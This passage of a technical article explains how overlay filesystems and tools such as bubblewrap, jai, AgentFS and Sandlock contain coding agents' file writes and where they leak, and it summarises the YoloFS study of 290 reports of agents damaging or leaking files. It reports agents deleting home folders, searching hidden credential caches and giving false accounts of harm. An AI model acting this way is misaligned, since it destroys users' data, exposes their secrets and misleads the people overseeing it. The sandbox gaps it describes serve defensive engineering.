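With `--tmp-overlay`, neither the host nor the sandboxed program can reach the writable layer, so Ana can't review or commit the changes, which vanish when the last process exits. To keep some of them, she can use `--overlay` instead and name two folders of her own as the upper and work directories. If those folders are on a tmpfs, the changes stay in RAM but outlast the program.

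bubblewrap's `--size` option limits only a tmpfs that the user creates with `--tmpfs`. It has no effect on a temporary overlay, which presumably gets the default limit.

A user namespace normally contains only the account of the user who created it, and overlayfs cannot copy a file to the writable layer if the file's owner is not in the namespace. Trying to change such a file produces the confusing error "Value too large for defined data type", even if the file's permissions would allow the change.

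Before version 0.12.0, bubblewrap mishandled symbolic links, so setting up a sandbox that contained an attacker's files could create files on the host (McVittie, *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, 2026; Red Hat, *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap*, 2026).

### One line added to a 2 GB file

A copy-up copies the whole file, even if the program changes only one byte. The kernel first tries to *clone* the file, creating a second file that shares the first one's disk blocks. This fails here because cloning works only within one filesystem, and the base files are on a disk while the writable layer is on tmpfs. However, the kernel skips most *holes*, which are unwritten parts of a file that take up no disk space. A 50 GB disk image with 3 GB of data would therefore need little more than 3 GB of memory.

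How much overlayfs copies also depends on how the program opens the file. In a shell, `echo done >> big.log` appends a line, so overlayfs has to copy the old contents, but `echo done > big.log` empties the file first, so overlayfs copies none of them.

The memory runs out sooner than one might expect. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Tmpfs*, a tmpfs can by default grow to half of the machine's physical RAM, which is 8 GB on a machine with 16 GB. Suppose Ana's project contains five log files of exactly 2 GB each, and a script appends one short line to each of them. tmpfs allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, so each new line takes up another 4 KB:

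| File | Free before opening | Needed for the copy | Used after adding the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a.log` | 8 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB + 4 KB |
| `b.log` | 6 GB − 4 KB | 2 GB | 4 GB + 8 KB |
| `c.log` | 4 GB − 8 KB | 2 GB | 6 GB + 12 KB |
| `d.log` | 2 GB − 12 KB | 2 GB | The copy fails |

The fourth file doesn't fit because the available space is 12 KB too small, and the fifth fails for the same reason. By then the script has used 6 GB of memory to add three lines of text. On a real machine the limit is slightly below 8 GB because the kernel reserves some RAM for itself, but the fourth file would still be the first to fail.

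The Linux kernel makes the copy during `open`, so that call fails with "No space left on device" before the script has tried to write anything. A programmer who expects a full disk to cause errors only in `write` may not have handled this case.

The script can still read `d.log`, because reads come from the disk. Overlayfs also deletes the incomplete copy, so almost 2 GB are free again and the script can keep creating small files. While the copy is under way, however, the tmpfs fills up, and writes by other programs in the same overlay may fail.

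An agent that sees this error may try to make room by deleting files. Deleting `a.log` would free the 2 GB its copy occupies, but deleting `e.log` would not help, because that file is on the disk and the overlay only adds a whiteout. The agent has no obvious way to tell which deletions would free space.

Even when there is enough memory, copying a 2 GB file from a disk that reads 500 MB per second takes about four seconds, and the program waits in `open` until the copy is complete. Later reads and writes go to the copy, with almost no overhead from overlayfs.

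Very small files also waste memory because each one takes up a full page. With 4 KB pages, half a million 100-byte files contain 50 MB of text but use about 2 GB of memory. By default, tmpfs limits the number of files to half the number of memory pages, or about 2.1 million on a machine with 16 GB of RAM.

### A tmpfs without a limit

An administrator can remove the size limit by mounting the tmpfs with `size=0`. In the example, all five logs would then fit, and the script would finish with 10 GB in the writable layer. Seven such logs would use 14 GB, leaving about 2 GB for the kernel and all other programs, and an eighth would use up that remainder.

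Swap space only delays the problem. When memory runs out, the kernel normally kills a process to reclaim its memory. This doesn't free the memory used by files in a tmpfs, because they belong to the mount and remain after the process ends. According to the documentation, the machine will deadlock if a tmpfs is too large for it. The script would not have damaged any base files, but Ana would have to restart the computer and lose any unsaved work in other programs.

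The default limit isn't always safe either. If Ana's browser and editor need 10 GB of her 16 GB, a tmpfs of 8 GB is too large, so the administrator should set the limit according to how much memory is usually free. A remount can change the limit while the program runs, but not to less than the tmpfs already contains.

If memory is short, the system swaps parts of the captured files from RAM to disk, which may matter if they contain passwords. The mount option `noswap` prevents this, but then the system cannot relieve a memory shortage by swapping out those files.

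gVisor (2023), a sandbox that runs containers on a kernel of its own, also used a tmpfs as the writable layer, and large writes could exhaust the container's memory limit. Its developers therefore moved the contents of all files in the tmpfs to one large file on the host's disk. The program sees no difference, and the sandbox can still discard the changes, but a 2 GB copy now takes up disk space instead of memory.

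### Renaming files and changing permissions

Like just-bash's overlay, overlayfs renames a base file by copying it and leaving a whiteout under the old name. Renaming a 2 GB log therefore uses 2 GB of memory.

By default, overlayfs refuses to rename a folder that exists in the base files. It returns the error `EXDEV`, which normally means that a program has tried to move something to another filesystem. The `mv` command then copies the folder's contents and deletes the originals, so moving a 3 GB folder uses 3 GB of memory. Programs without this fallback fail. In Python, for example, `shutil.move` makes the copy, but `os.rename` raises an error.

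With the mount option `redirect_dir=on`, renaming a folder from the base layer does not copy its files into RAM. Overlayfs creates only the folder itself in the writable layer and stores its original path in an extended attribute. When a program opens a file in the renamed folder, overlayfs uses that path to find the file in the base layer.

Another option, `metacopy=on`, does something similar for single files. If a program changes only a file's owner or permissions, overlayfs copies just this metadata and keeps reading the contents from the base file. It copies the contents if a program later opens the file for writing. Szeredi (2018), in *[GIT PULL] overlayfs update for 4.19*, introduced the feature and extended it to renamed files.

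For a 2 GB base file, the two options change the memory use as follows:

| Operation | Default | With both options |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | None | None |
| Delete the file | Almost none | Almost none |
| Replace the contents with 1 KB of text | One page | One page |
| Change the permissions | 2 GB | Almost none |
| Rename the file | 2 GB | Almost none |
| Rename its folder with `mv` | 2 GB | Almost none |
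| Add a line | 2 GB | 2 GB |

The options save much memory, but they make it harder to commit the changes. After a metadata-only copy, the file in the upper directory has the right size but no data. If an agent changes the permissions of a 2 GB log and Ana then copies the upper directory over her project, she would replace the log with 2 GB of zeros. A tool that commits such changes has to read the files through the merged view while the overlay is still mounted.

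Some users can't turn on these options because overlayfs by default stores its metadata in extended attributes that only an administrator can set. Since Linux 6.12, overlayfs refuses to mount inside a container if the mount requests features that the container lacks the privileges to use, instead of failing later, according to Torvalds in *Merge tag 'ovl-update-6.12'*. bubblewrap's overlays are also unprivileged, so they probably copy renamed files in full.

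Brown also advises against `metacopy` when a layer comes from an untrusted source, such as someone else's USB stick, because forged attributes could expose other base files. In Ana's overlay, the administrator has just created an empty upper directory, and the agent lacks permission to set these attributes.

### Where an overlay behaves differently from a disk

Most programs run normally in an overlay. Most exceptions arise because a base file and its copy are separate files, so one program may still be using the base file when another changes the copy.

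One such problem affected files that a program had opened before the copy-up. In this example, the shell opens `list.txt` for reading as descriptor 3, adds a line through a second descriptor and then reads from the first:

```
exec 3< list.txt; echo milk >> list.txt
cat <&3      # before Linux 4.19: "milk" is missing
```

Before Linux 4.19, descriptor 3 would continue to read the base file even after overlayfs had copied it to the writable layer. Since 4.19, overlayfs checks at each read whether a copy exists and, if so, reads from the copy. Szeredi described this change in *vfs* (2018).

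The problem remains for files that a program has mapped into memory. Suppose `port.txt` contains 8080, and a Python program that has imported `mmap` runs these two lines:

```
f = open("port.txt"); m = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0, access=mmap.ACCESS_READ)
open("port.txt", "r+").write("9"); print(m[:4])      # prints b'8080'
```

On an ordinary disk, the second line would print `b'9080'`, because the mapping and the file share the same memory. In the overlay, the mapping still shows the base file. This happens even if the program creates the mapping after the change, as long as it opened the file before the change. The same descriptor then gives the new contents when read and the old contents when mapped.

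Hard links come apart when overlayfs copies the file. Here Ana has created the second name on the real disk before the administrator mounts the overlay:

```
ln list.txt copy.txt                      # on the disk, before mounting
echo milk >> list.txt; cat copy.txt       # in the overlay: no "milk"
```

Overlayfs copies the file under the name `list.txt` only, so `copy.txt` still refers to the base file. The kernel version of Alcatraz kept a table of file identities to prevent this. Overlayfs has a similar index, which the administrator can turn on with `index=on` if the base filesystem supports it.

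For a coding agent, the most troublesome restriction concerns edits by the user. Brown states that nobody may change the base files while the overlay is mounted. If somebody does, the overlay's behaviour is undefined, although the kernel will not crash or deadlock:

```
echo kiwi >> /home/ana/shop/list.txt      # Ana, on the host
cat /mnt/trial/list.txt                   # may or may not include "kiwi"
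```

If the agent hasn't changed `list.txt`, it will often see Ana's new line. But overlayfs caches earlier lookups, and many editors save a file by replacing it with a new one, so the agent may keep reading the old version. If the agent has already changed the file, it sees only its own copy. Alcatraz was designed for a host that stays in use during the run, but with overlayfs, Ana should leave the project alone until the agent has finished.

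She could also give the overlay a base that doesn't change, such as a read-only snapshot of her project, and keep editing the original. Some filesystems, including btrfs, can create snapshots quickly because they share unchanged data with the original. Goldstein (2026), in *[GIT PULL] overlayfs updates for 7.0*, relaxed a mount-option rule for a related arrangement, in which the base files are on a cloned btrfs filesystem and the writable layer is on another filesystem.

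Brown also lists smaller differences. Reading a base file doesn't update its last access time. Linux normally stops programs from overwriting an executable that is running, but overlayfs allows this for a base file because the change goes to a copy. If the layers are on two filesystems, the number that identifies a file may change while the overlay is mounted. A backup tool that recognises files by this number might then treat an old file as a new one.

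### Paths and files outside the overlay

An overlay redirects only the changes that programs make through the merged view. In the first example the merged view is at `/mnt/trial`, but Ana's project is still at `/home/ana/shop`. A script that runs `rm /home/ana/shop/old.log` would delete the real file.

To prevent this, the administrator can mount the overlay over `/home/ana/shop` itself, preferably in a separate mount namespace so that Ana's own programs still use the real folder. bubblewrap does the same with `/home/ana`. But a mount affects only later path lookups. If a shell is already in `/home/ana/shop` when the overlay is mounted, the shell stays in the original folder, and `rm old.log` deletes the real file. To reach the overlay, the shell has to enter the folder again by its full path.

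The overlay doesn't include other filesystems mounted below the base folder. If Ana keeps her photos on a second disk at `/home/ana/photos`, a program in an overlay of `/home/ana` finds an empty folder there. If somebody then mounts the photo disk inside the merged view so that the program can read the pictures, the program can also delete the real photos, unless that mount is read-only or has its own overlay.

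Overlayfs doesn't redirect writes to device files, because they represent devices rather than stored data. If a program opens `/dev/sda`, which represents a whole disk, and writes to it, the data goes to the disk itself, provided the program has permission. A sandbox should therefore provide its own small `/dev`, as bubblewrap does with `--dev`, or mount the overlay with the `nodev` option, which disables device files on that mount.

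A socket file is an address at which another process accepts connections. The database server PostgreSQL usually has one under `/run`, and any changes a sandboxed program makes through the server bypass the overlay. Making `/run` read-only doesn't prevent this, because connecting to a socket doesn't change its file. In Ana's bubblewrap command, `--ro-bind / /` leaves such sockets visible even though the sandbox has no network. She could hide them by adding `--tmpfs /run`, which mounts an empty folder there.

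`/proc` is a separate filesystem through which programs can read information about running processes and change kernel settings. A program with administrator rights can write to a file under `/proc/sys` and change how the whole machine handles memory or network traffic. Unmounting the overlay does not undo the change. `/proc` can also give a program access to files that other processes have open. bubblewrap limits this access if it gives the sandbox both its own process namespace and its own `/proc`, which then lists only the sandbox's processes.

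Using a network folder in an overlay can weaken confidentiality. Overlayfs checks each access twice, once with the permissions of the program's account and once with those of the account that created the mount. But a file server may have its own rules that the first check doesn't cover, and the server receives requests only from the account that created the mount. If that account belongs to an administrator, a program in the overlay may be able to read files that the server would have refused to the program's own account.

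## jai, AgentFS and Sandlock: redirected writes for ordinary programs

Anyone who mounts an overlay by hand has to find each of these gaps and close it with another mount or option. jai, AgentFS and Sandlock do much of this work automatically and start an agent with a single command. A computer science professor at Stanford wrote jai, and the database company Turso develops AgentFS. Sandlock comes from Cong Wang of Multikernel Technologies and Yusheng Zheng of the University of California, Santa Cruz. All three run ordinary programs, so an agent can compile and test a project as well as edit it.

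They store the captured changes in different places, usually on disk:

| Tool | What intercepts the writes | Where the changes go | How Ana keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| jai, casual mode | overlayfs in the kernel | The folder `.jai/default.changes` in her home folder | Copies them by hand |
| AgentFS | A FUSE process | A SQLite database file | Applies them by hand, or has the agent push a git branch |
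| Sandlock | A supervising process | A folder in the system's temporary directory | Automatic commit if the program succeeds |

On Linux distributions that keep the temporary directory on tmpfs, Sandlock's changes are in RAM without any extra setting. A jai user can get much the same result by pointing `--storage` at a folder on a tmpfs.

### jai's casual mode

Suppose Ana runs `jai codex` in `/home/ana/shop`. Codex starts in *casual mode*, the default. jai mounts an overlay over her home folder, gives Codex a private `/tmp` and makes the rest of the host read-only. But jai grants full access to the folder where the user starts it, here `/home/ana/shop`, so the agent's edits appear in the real project immediately.

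| Codex's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete `/home/ana/photos` | Whiteouts in the overlay; the real photos remain |
| Edit `/home/ana/.bashrc` | An edited copy in `/home/ana/.jai/default.changes` |
| Delete `/home/ana/shop/prices.csv` | Deletes the real file |
| Edit `/etc/hosts` | Fails, because the folder is read-only |
| Read `/home/ana/taxes.pdf` | Returns the real contents |
| Send `taxes.pdf` to another computer | Succeeds |

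If Codex had run this way in July 2026, the mistaken deletion of the home folder would have destroyed the current project but left the rest of the folder intact. jai's *Security Model* warns of this outcome.

Ana can protect the project too by starting the agent with `jai -D codex`, which includes the project in the overlay like the rest of her home folder. jai requires this option if she starts it in the home folder itself, because the agent would otherwise have direct access to everything there.

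She could also leave the project writable and make only its `.git` folder read-only, which takes one line in a configuration file. If the agent then deleted the project, she could restore everything except the edits she hadn't committed. However, the agent could no longer make commits.

jai has no command for applying the captured changes. jai's *FAQ* tells users to unmount the overlay with `jai -u` and copy the files back. This works for new and edited files, but Ana has to carry out the deletions herself, because the overlay records them only as whiteouts. Nothing warns her if she has edited the same file in the meantime. `jai -u` also erases the private `/tmp`, so she should first save anything she needs from there.

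The overlay stays mounted after the agent exits, and all unnamed sandboxes share it. If Codex edits `.bashrc` on Monday, another agent that Ana starts on Friday gets the edited version. Between the two runs, Ana changes files in her real home folder, which is the base of the mounted overlay. According to Brown's document, the result is undefined. The jai manual says that overlayfs "can be flaky" and recommends `jai -u` when a sandbox stops working. Changes to the base files may be one cause.

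Unlike bubblewrap, jai needs administrator rights to set up its mounts. Users either start it with `sudo` or install it as a *setuid* program, which Linux runs with the administrator's rights no matter who starts it, so a flaw in jai could affect the whole machine. For example, a hostile process could try to win a race by replacing a folder with a symbolic link after jai checks the folder but before the mount. jai requires Linux 6.13 or later because that version can use an already open folder as an overlay layer, which makes such races much easier to avoid.

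jai's *Comparison* gives the overlay as an advantage over bubblewrap, which supposedly cannot create one without extra software. This is out of date, since bubblewrap's `--tmp-overlay` option does so. The remaining advantage is convenience. `jai codex` replaces a bubblewrap command with a dozen or so options, and people are more likely to use a sandbox that takes two words to start.

### Secrets in casual mode

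In jai's casual mode, an agent cannot change an access token in Ana's home folder, but it may be able to read the token and send it to another computer. The agent runs under Ana's account, so the kernel lets it read almost everything she can, and jai does not restrict the network. Discarding the overlay removes the agent's changes but not any copy of the token it has sent elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's search through hidden credential caches, described in OpenAI's system card, consisted largely of such reads.

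jai's partial remedy is to *mask* files. It places a whiteout over each file or folder on a list, so the agent finds nothing there. The default list includes `.ssh` and `.gnupg`, which usually contain private keys. Ana can add others with the `--mask` option, or delete them from the merged view while working outside the sandbox.

Such a list protects only secrets in places that somebody thought to list. If Ana masks `.netrc`, which holds login names and passwords, the agent can still read `.netrc~`, a backup that her editor made when she last changed a password. Masks also work only in the home folder, because the overlay covers nothing else. The agent can still read a password file in `/srv` if Ana's account can, and it can read a `.env` file in the project because it has direct access to the project.

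jai applies masks when it creates the overlay, and the overlay stays mounted between runs. If Ana later adds a file to the mask list, the agent can still read it until she runs `jai -u` and starts jai again.

Environment variables have the same problem. By default, jai removes those whose names match patterns such as `*_TOKEN` and `*_PASSWORD`, but a password in a variable with an unexpected name still reaches the agent. Ana can avoid this by removing every variable and then naming the few that the agent needs, such as `PATH` and `HOME`. The same approach is harder for files in casual mode, because that mode is meant to show the agent her usual home folder. YoloFS instead asks the user before a sensitive read.

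### A separate account in strict mode

*Strict mode* relies on the kernel's permission check instead of a list. jai runs the agent under a separate system account, also called `jai`, and gives it an empty home folder. If only Ana's account may read a file, the kernel refuses the agent's request, whatever the file's name or location. The agent then can't read the forgotten backup of `.netrc`, and Ana doesn't have to do anything to block it.

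The project's files belong to Ana, so the separate `jai` account could not normally change them. jai solves this with an *id-mapped mount*. Linux stores a file's owner as a number, and this kind of mount translates that number during access. The project therefore appears to belong to `jai` inside the sandbox, but its files still belong to Ana on disk.

Strict mode has no overlay. The agent's writes to its home folder go to a real folder, such as `/home/ana/.jai/claude.home`, and its writes to the project change the real project. The agent has to log in again, because its settings and credentials are in Ana's real home folder. Each named sandbox has its own home, so agents in different sandboxes cannot read each other's access keys.

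*Bare mode* is for home folders on NFS, a protocol for using folders on another computer. Linux does not support id-mapped mounts on NFS, so jai gives the agent an empty home folder but runs it under Ana's account. This hides the contents of her home folder but not her private files elsewhere.

According to jai's *Modes* and the security page, the three modes differ as follows:

| | Casual | Strict | Bare |
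|---|---|---|---|
| Home folder | Overlay of the real one | Empty private folder | Empty private folder |
| Account | Ana's | `jai` | Ana's |
| Folder where jai starts | Directly writable | Directly writable | Directly writable |
| Unmasked secrets in Ana's home folder | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |
| Ana's private files outside it | Readable | Not readable | Readable |
| Files that every account may read, such as `/etc/passwd` | Readable | Readable | Readable |
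| Network | Open | Open | Open |

Strict mode therefore reduces what an agent can steal but doesn't stop it from sending what it can read. A project's source code may be confidential, and the agent needs to read it to work.

All three modes hide the host's processes from the agent, so it cannot kill them or inspect their memory. They also replace the folder under `/run/user` where many of the user's programs keep their sockets. Ana can reopen parts of it, but this may give the agent much more access. According to the manual, if she exposes the socket of the text editor Emacs, the agent can open files in her editor, but it can also make the editor run arbitrary code outside the sandbox.

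jai leaves some access open by default. Device files are subject only to their usual permissions, and the agent can use any file descriptor it inherits from Ana's shell. The manual includes a script that closes these descriptors. Access to the graphical display may let a program read the clipboard or send keystrokes to other windows. jai's author describes it as protection against mistakes by broadly trusted programs, and recommends a container or virtual machine for code from unknown sources.

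### AgentFS and its route through FUSE

AgentFS implements its overlay in an ordinary process instead of using the kernel's, as jai does. The base layer is the folder where Ana starts AgentFS, and the writable layer is a SQLite database, a single file that programs can query with SQL. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes basic rules for reads, changes and deletions that match those of overlayfs.

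An agent's programs know nothing about SQLite, so AgentFS uses FUSE to make the database look like a normal folder. If a program appends a line to `list.txt`, the operation takes this route:

1. The program makes a system call, and the kernel finds that the path belongs to a FUSE mount.
2. The FUSE module in the kernel turns the operation into a message for the AgentFS process.
3. AgentFS looks for `list.txt` in the database. If it finds only the base file, it copies the whole file into the database.
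4. AgentFS adds the new line to this copy.
5. The reply goes back through the FUSE module, and the program continues.

Each such exchange takes time because the processor has to switch between the program, the kernel and AgentFS. To reduce the number of exchanges, the kernel caches recently used file contents for repeated reads, and collects writes to pass to AgentFS later. Enberg says in *AgentFS with FUSE* that this makes typical operations as fast as on an ordinary disk, except for first reads and `fsync`, the call a program uses to wait until its data is safely stored. The claim needs better evidence, because the post's only timing is of a `git clone` that took about two seconds, with no comparison to an ordinary disk. Solitude, which also used FUSE, was slow at unpacking many small files, and an agent does similar work when it installs packages.

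The database takes up less space than a copy of the project, but how much less depends on the size of the files that change. Turso's example is a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes, which needs about 1 MB. This is right if the changed files total 1 MB, but if an agent adds one line to a 2 GB log, the database needs 2 GB, as with overlayfs.

A database also has advantages over a folder of changed files. Ana can copy it to make a snapshot, move it to another computer or search it for every file the agent created. She can open a second terminal in the same session to watch the agent, or give two agents separate sessions on the same project and compare the results.

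### Why AgentFS needs more than its overlay

The FUSE mount covers only the project folder. A program that writes to `/home/ana/photos` uses a path outside it, and the kernel passes that operation directly to the disk. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* states that the overlay alone does not prevent this, and describes how the command `agentfs run` deals with it on Linux:

1. AgentFS creates a user namespace and a mount namespace for the agent, so that changes to the table of mounts do not affect Ana's other programs.
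2. It makes a *bind mount* of each folder that should stay writable. A bind mount attaches an existing folder as a mount of its own, which can have its own read-only setting.
3. It remounts everything else as read-only.
4. It attaches the overlay at the project's usual path.

With AgentFS, trying to delete the photos fails with an error, while deleting files in the project affects only the database. This is almost the reverse of jai's casual mode, which redirects writes in the home folder and leaves the project exposed. AgentFS's choice seems safer for a coding agent, since most of the agent's work and probably most of its mistakes happen in the project.

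AgentFS leaves some real folders writable. In Turso's example of starting Claude Code, it lists four exceptions in the home folder, where agents and package managers keep settings and downloads: `.claude`, `.claude.json`, `.local` and `.npm`. But `.local` often also contains programs the user runs, so if an agent replaces one of them, the user may later start the altered version outside the sandbox. According to Turso's *CLI Reference*, the user can remove all the default exceptions with `--no-default-allows` and add back individual folders with `--allow`.

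`/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev` and `/tmp` also remain writable because many programs need them. The kernel still checks permissions there, so an ordinary user cannot change most kernel settings. But `/tmp` is the host's real temporary directory, and the agent can delete any of Ana's files there. jai avoids this by giving each sandbox its own `/tmp`.

AgentFS also lets the agent read every file that Ana's account can read, and Turso's recommended way of finishing a task depends on this. In Turso's *Agentic Coding*, the user asks the agent to create a git branch, commit the changes and push them to a server. The agent needs network access and Ana's git credentials for this. Alternatively, the user can list the changes with `agentfs diff` and apply them by hand, or discard them by deleting the database file.

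macOS has no built-in FUSE, and installing it requires a kernel extension that can stop working after a system update. On a Mac, AgentFS instead runs an NFS server on the same computer and mounts its folder through the NFS support that macOS already has. The overlay works the same way. macOS also has no mount namespaces, so AgentFS starts the agent with `sandbox-exec`, a built-in tool that enforces a list of rules. The rules allow all reads and restrict writes to the NFS mount and the exceptions.

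Turso's README for AgentFS says that this isolation "cannot be bypassed" and is suitable for untrusted agents. That claim is too strong, because some paths remain writable and reads are unrestricted. The README also calls AgentFS alpha software and recommends combining it with Docker's sandboxes, which are meant for running agents safely.

### Fixed rules and a supervisor in Sandlock

Sandlock needs neither administrator rights nor a mount. The kernel enforces every rule that can be decided before the program starts, and a supervising process handles the rest (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

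The fixed rules use two Linux features. With *Landlock*, a process gives up access to files and network ports. It can add restrictions later but never remove any, and its child processes inherit them. *seccomp* checks the number of each system call against a filter and can block the call. Neither check requires another process, so both take very little time.

Other decisions cannot be made in advance because they depend on which file the program tries to change or which address it tries to contact. For these calls, the seccomp filter pauses the program and notifies the supervisor, as in the general scheme at the start. Sandlock is fail-closed, so it refuses an operation if neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce the rule without a race condition.

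Ana could test a build like this:

```
sandlock run --workdir /home/ana/shop -w /home/ana/shop \
  -r /etc -r /bin -r /lib -r /usr --dry-run -- make
```

`--workdir` turns on redirection for the project folder, and each `-r` names a folder that the build may read. The build can't read anything else, including the rest of Ana's home folder. This protects secrets better than masking does, because forgetting an entry makes the build fail instead of exposing a file. The build also has no network access unless she allows it, for example with `--net-allow github.com:443`.

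Wang and Zheng point out that an agent with access to a legitimate service may send stolen data to an attacker's account or page at the same address. Sandlock can therefore restrict individual web requests by method and path. For encrypted connections, this works only if the program accepts a certificate from Sandlock, so that Sandlock can read the traffic.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages. One stage reads private files but has no network access, and the next has network access but cannot open the files. A pipe carries data between them, which is the only way the private data can get out. The kernel enforces the separation, but Sandlock does not check what the first stage writes to the pipe, so the developer has to choose the stages sensibly.

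### How Sandlock redirects a write

Suppose a shell in the sandbox runs `echo milk >> list.txt`:

1. The shell calls `openat` with the path and a flag that means "append".
2. The kernel pauses the shell and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads the path from the shell's memory and finds that it lies in the redirected folder.
4. It copies `list.txt` to the writable layer, unless a copy is already there.
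5. It opens the copy and passes the file descriptor to the shell as the result of `openat`.
6. The shell writes "milk" through this descriptor, directly to the kernel.

The fifth step relies on a feature that Linux added in version 5.9. Kerrisk (2026) demonstrates it in a short program, *seccomp_unotify_openat.c*. Because the descriptor refers to the copy from the beginning, later writes need no supervision, and neither do changes made through a memory mapping of the file.

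The supervisor also has to intercept deletions and renames. It keeps deleted names in its own memory and merges both layers when a program lists a folder. Alcatraz worked much the same way in 2003, but it stopped the program at every system call, while Sandlock's filter lets most calls through.

The supervisor doesn't monitor writes to files that are already open, so it can enforce the limit on disk space only when a program opens a file for writing. According to its source code, Sandlock 0.7.0 measures the whole writable layer again each time this happens. With a limit of 1 GB, a program could open one file and write 5 GB to it, and only its next attempt to open a file for writing would fail. If the temporary directory is on tmpfs, those 5 GB take up the machine's memory.

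Permissions cause trouble here, as they did in Alcatraz. If version 0.7.0 lacks permission to read a base file, it creates an empty file in the writable layer and lets the program write to that, whereas opening the file on an ordinary disk would normally fail. A script that adds a line to a protected log would therefore appear to succeed, but its copy of the log would contain only the new line.

By default, Sandlock 0.8.3 commits changes when the program exits and discards them after an error, according to its README. An installation that fails halfway therefore leaves the real files unchanged, as with TxOS. But a mistaken `rm -rf` usually finishes without an error, so Sandlock would then delete the real files.

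With `--dry-run`, Sandlock lists the added, modified and deleted files, then discards the changes. If Ana approves of the list, she has to run the program again to apply the changes, and a language model may do something different the second time. A third setting suits an agent better because it keeps the captured files for inspection after the program ends.

### Races between the check and the action

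Sandlock has the same race condition as Alcatraz. Only the thread that made the system call waits, so another thread can change the path in memory after the supervisor has checked it.

For redirected files, the supervisor avoids this by opening the file itself and returning the descriptor, so the kernel never reads the program's path a second time. Likewise, for network connections, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to connect. After reading the program's memory, it also confirms that the paused call still exists, because if the program had ended, the supervisor could have read the memory of an unrelated process with the same process ID.

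Sandlock leaves ordinary path permissions to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel actually opens rather than the path string in the program's memory. Sandlock also closes all inherited file descriptors except standard input, output and error before the program starts.

Starting another program is harder to handle because the supervisor cannot do it on the caller's behalf. If the developer has supplied a function that inspects such calls, Sandlock first uses `ptrace` to freeze every thread and process that could change the arguments. If the freeze fails, Sandlock refuses the call.

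In June 2026, Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp in the Linux kernel, questioned whether supervisor notifications should serve as a security boundary, because they have so many special cases. Wang (2026) replied on the kernel mailing list that Sandlock would be the first user of a proposed kernel feature, and described the current `ptrace` workaround as ugly and slow. Cook's doubt applies less to Sandlock's fixed rules, which would still limit a program that had deceived the supervisor. But those rules may allow the program to write inside the redirected folder, where a call that the supervisor missed could change a real file.

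### Sandlock's measured speed and its limits

Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker, the widely used container software, and with no sandbox at all. The startup times below come from the README, the rest from the paper:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish `/bin/echo` | 2 ms | 7 ms | 307 ms |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
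| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Network round trip with the supervisor checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Startup time matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. If each command started a new sandbox, startup for 60 commands would take about 18 seconds with Docker and 0.3 seconds with Sandlock. The extra 35 microseconds per network round trip are negligible compared with a language model's response time, which is at least a tenth of a second.

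These figures are weak evidence of how redirected writes affect speed, because Redis is a database that works mainly in memory and it ran under Sandlock's default fixed rules. A compiler may open thousands of small files, and with redirection on, each `openat` call must go through the supervisor. Compilation took about 60% longer under the first version of Alcatraz. Sandlock should do better because it intercepts fewer calls, but the paper reports no measurement of a build with captured changes.

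The paper's effectiveness test has a similar gap because it didn't check whether redirection catches every kind of write. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file, contacting a forbidden host and starting too many processes, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them.

Sandlock can also capture changes with BranchFS, a FUSE filesystem that Wang and Zheng presented in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026). BranchFS handles file operations itself, so they don't have to go through the supervisor, and a program that reaches the space limit gets the usual error for a full disk. It is designed for several agents that try different solutions at once, each on its own branch of the files. Once one agent commits, BranchFS invalidates the other branches. This prevents conflicting commits without a comparison like Alcatraz's, but it also rejects a second agent's work when that agent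 changed entirely different files.

Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources from their threat model. Sandlock's memory limit counts what a program requests through certain system calls. This is enough for a buggy program, but it is weaker against a hostile one than the kernel's own limits. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many users.

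Like Alcatraz, Sandlock cannot take back a network message. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user commits the files. This resembles the mail proxy that Alcatraz's developers proposed, and would presumably fail in the same way when an agent needs a reply.

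## YoloFS: reviewing captured changes and blocking reads

jai, AgentFS and Sandlock protect against the accidents their developers had in mind. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, began with accidents that had already happened. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, then built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that addresses the causes they found. The name refers to "YOLO mode" (you only live once), a nickname for letting an agent run without asking for approval. They presented the work at SOSP 2026, a conference on operating systems.

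### What 290 reports describe

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They cover 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

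The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels and refined the definitions.

For the 207 incidents and attacks, they found the following. Each row leaves out reports that did not give the information:

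| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote or overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | In the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
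| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with much effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

Forty-two percent of the harm was outside the project, and 40% of the cases involved a permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. Another copied 110 legal documents and then deleted the originals, but it had copied only empty placeholders for files in iCloud.

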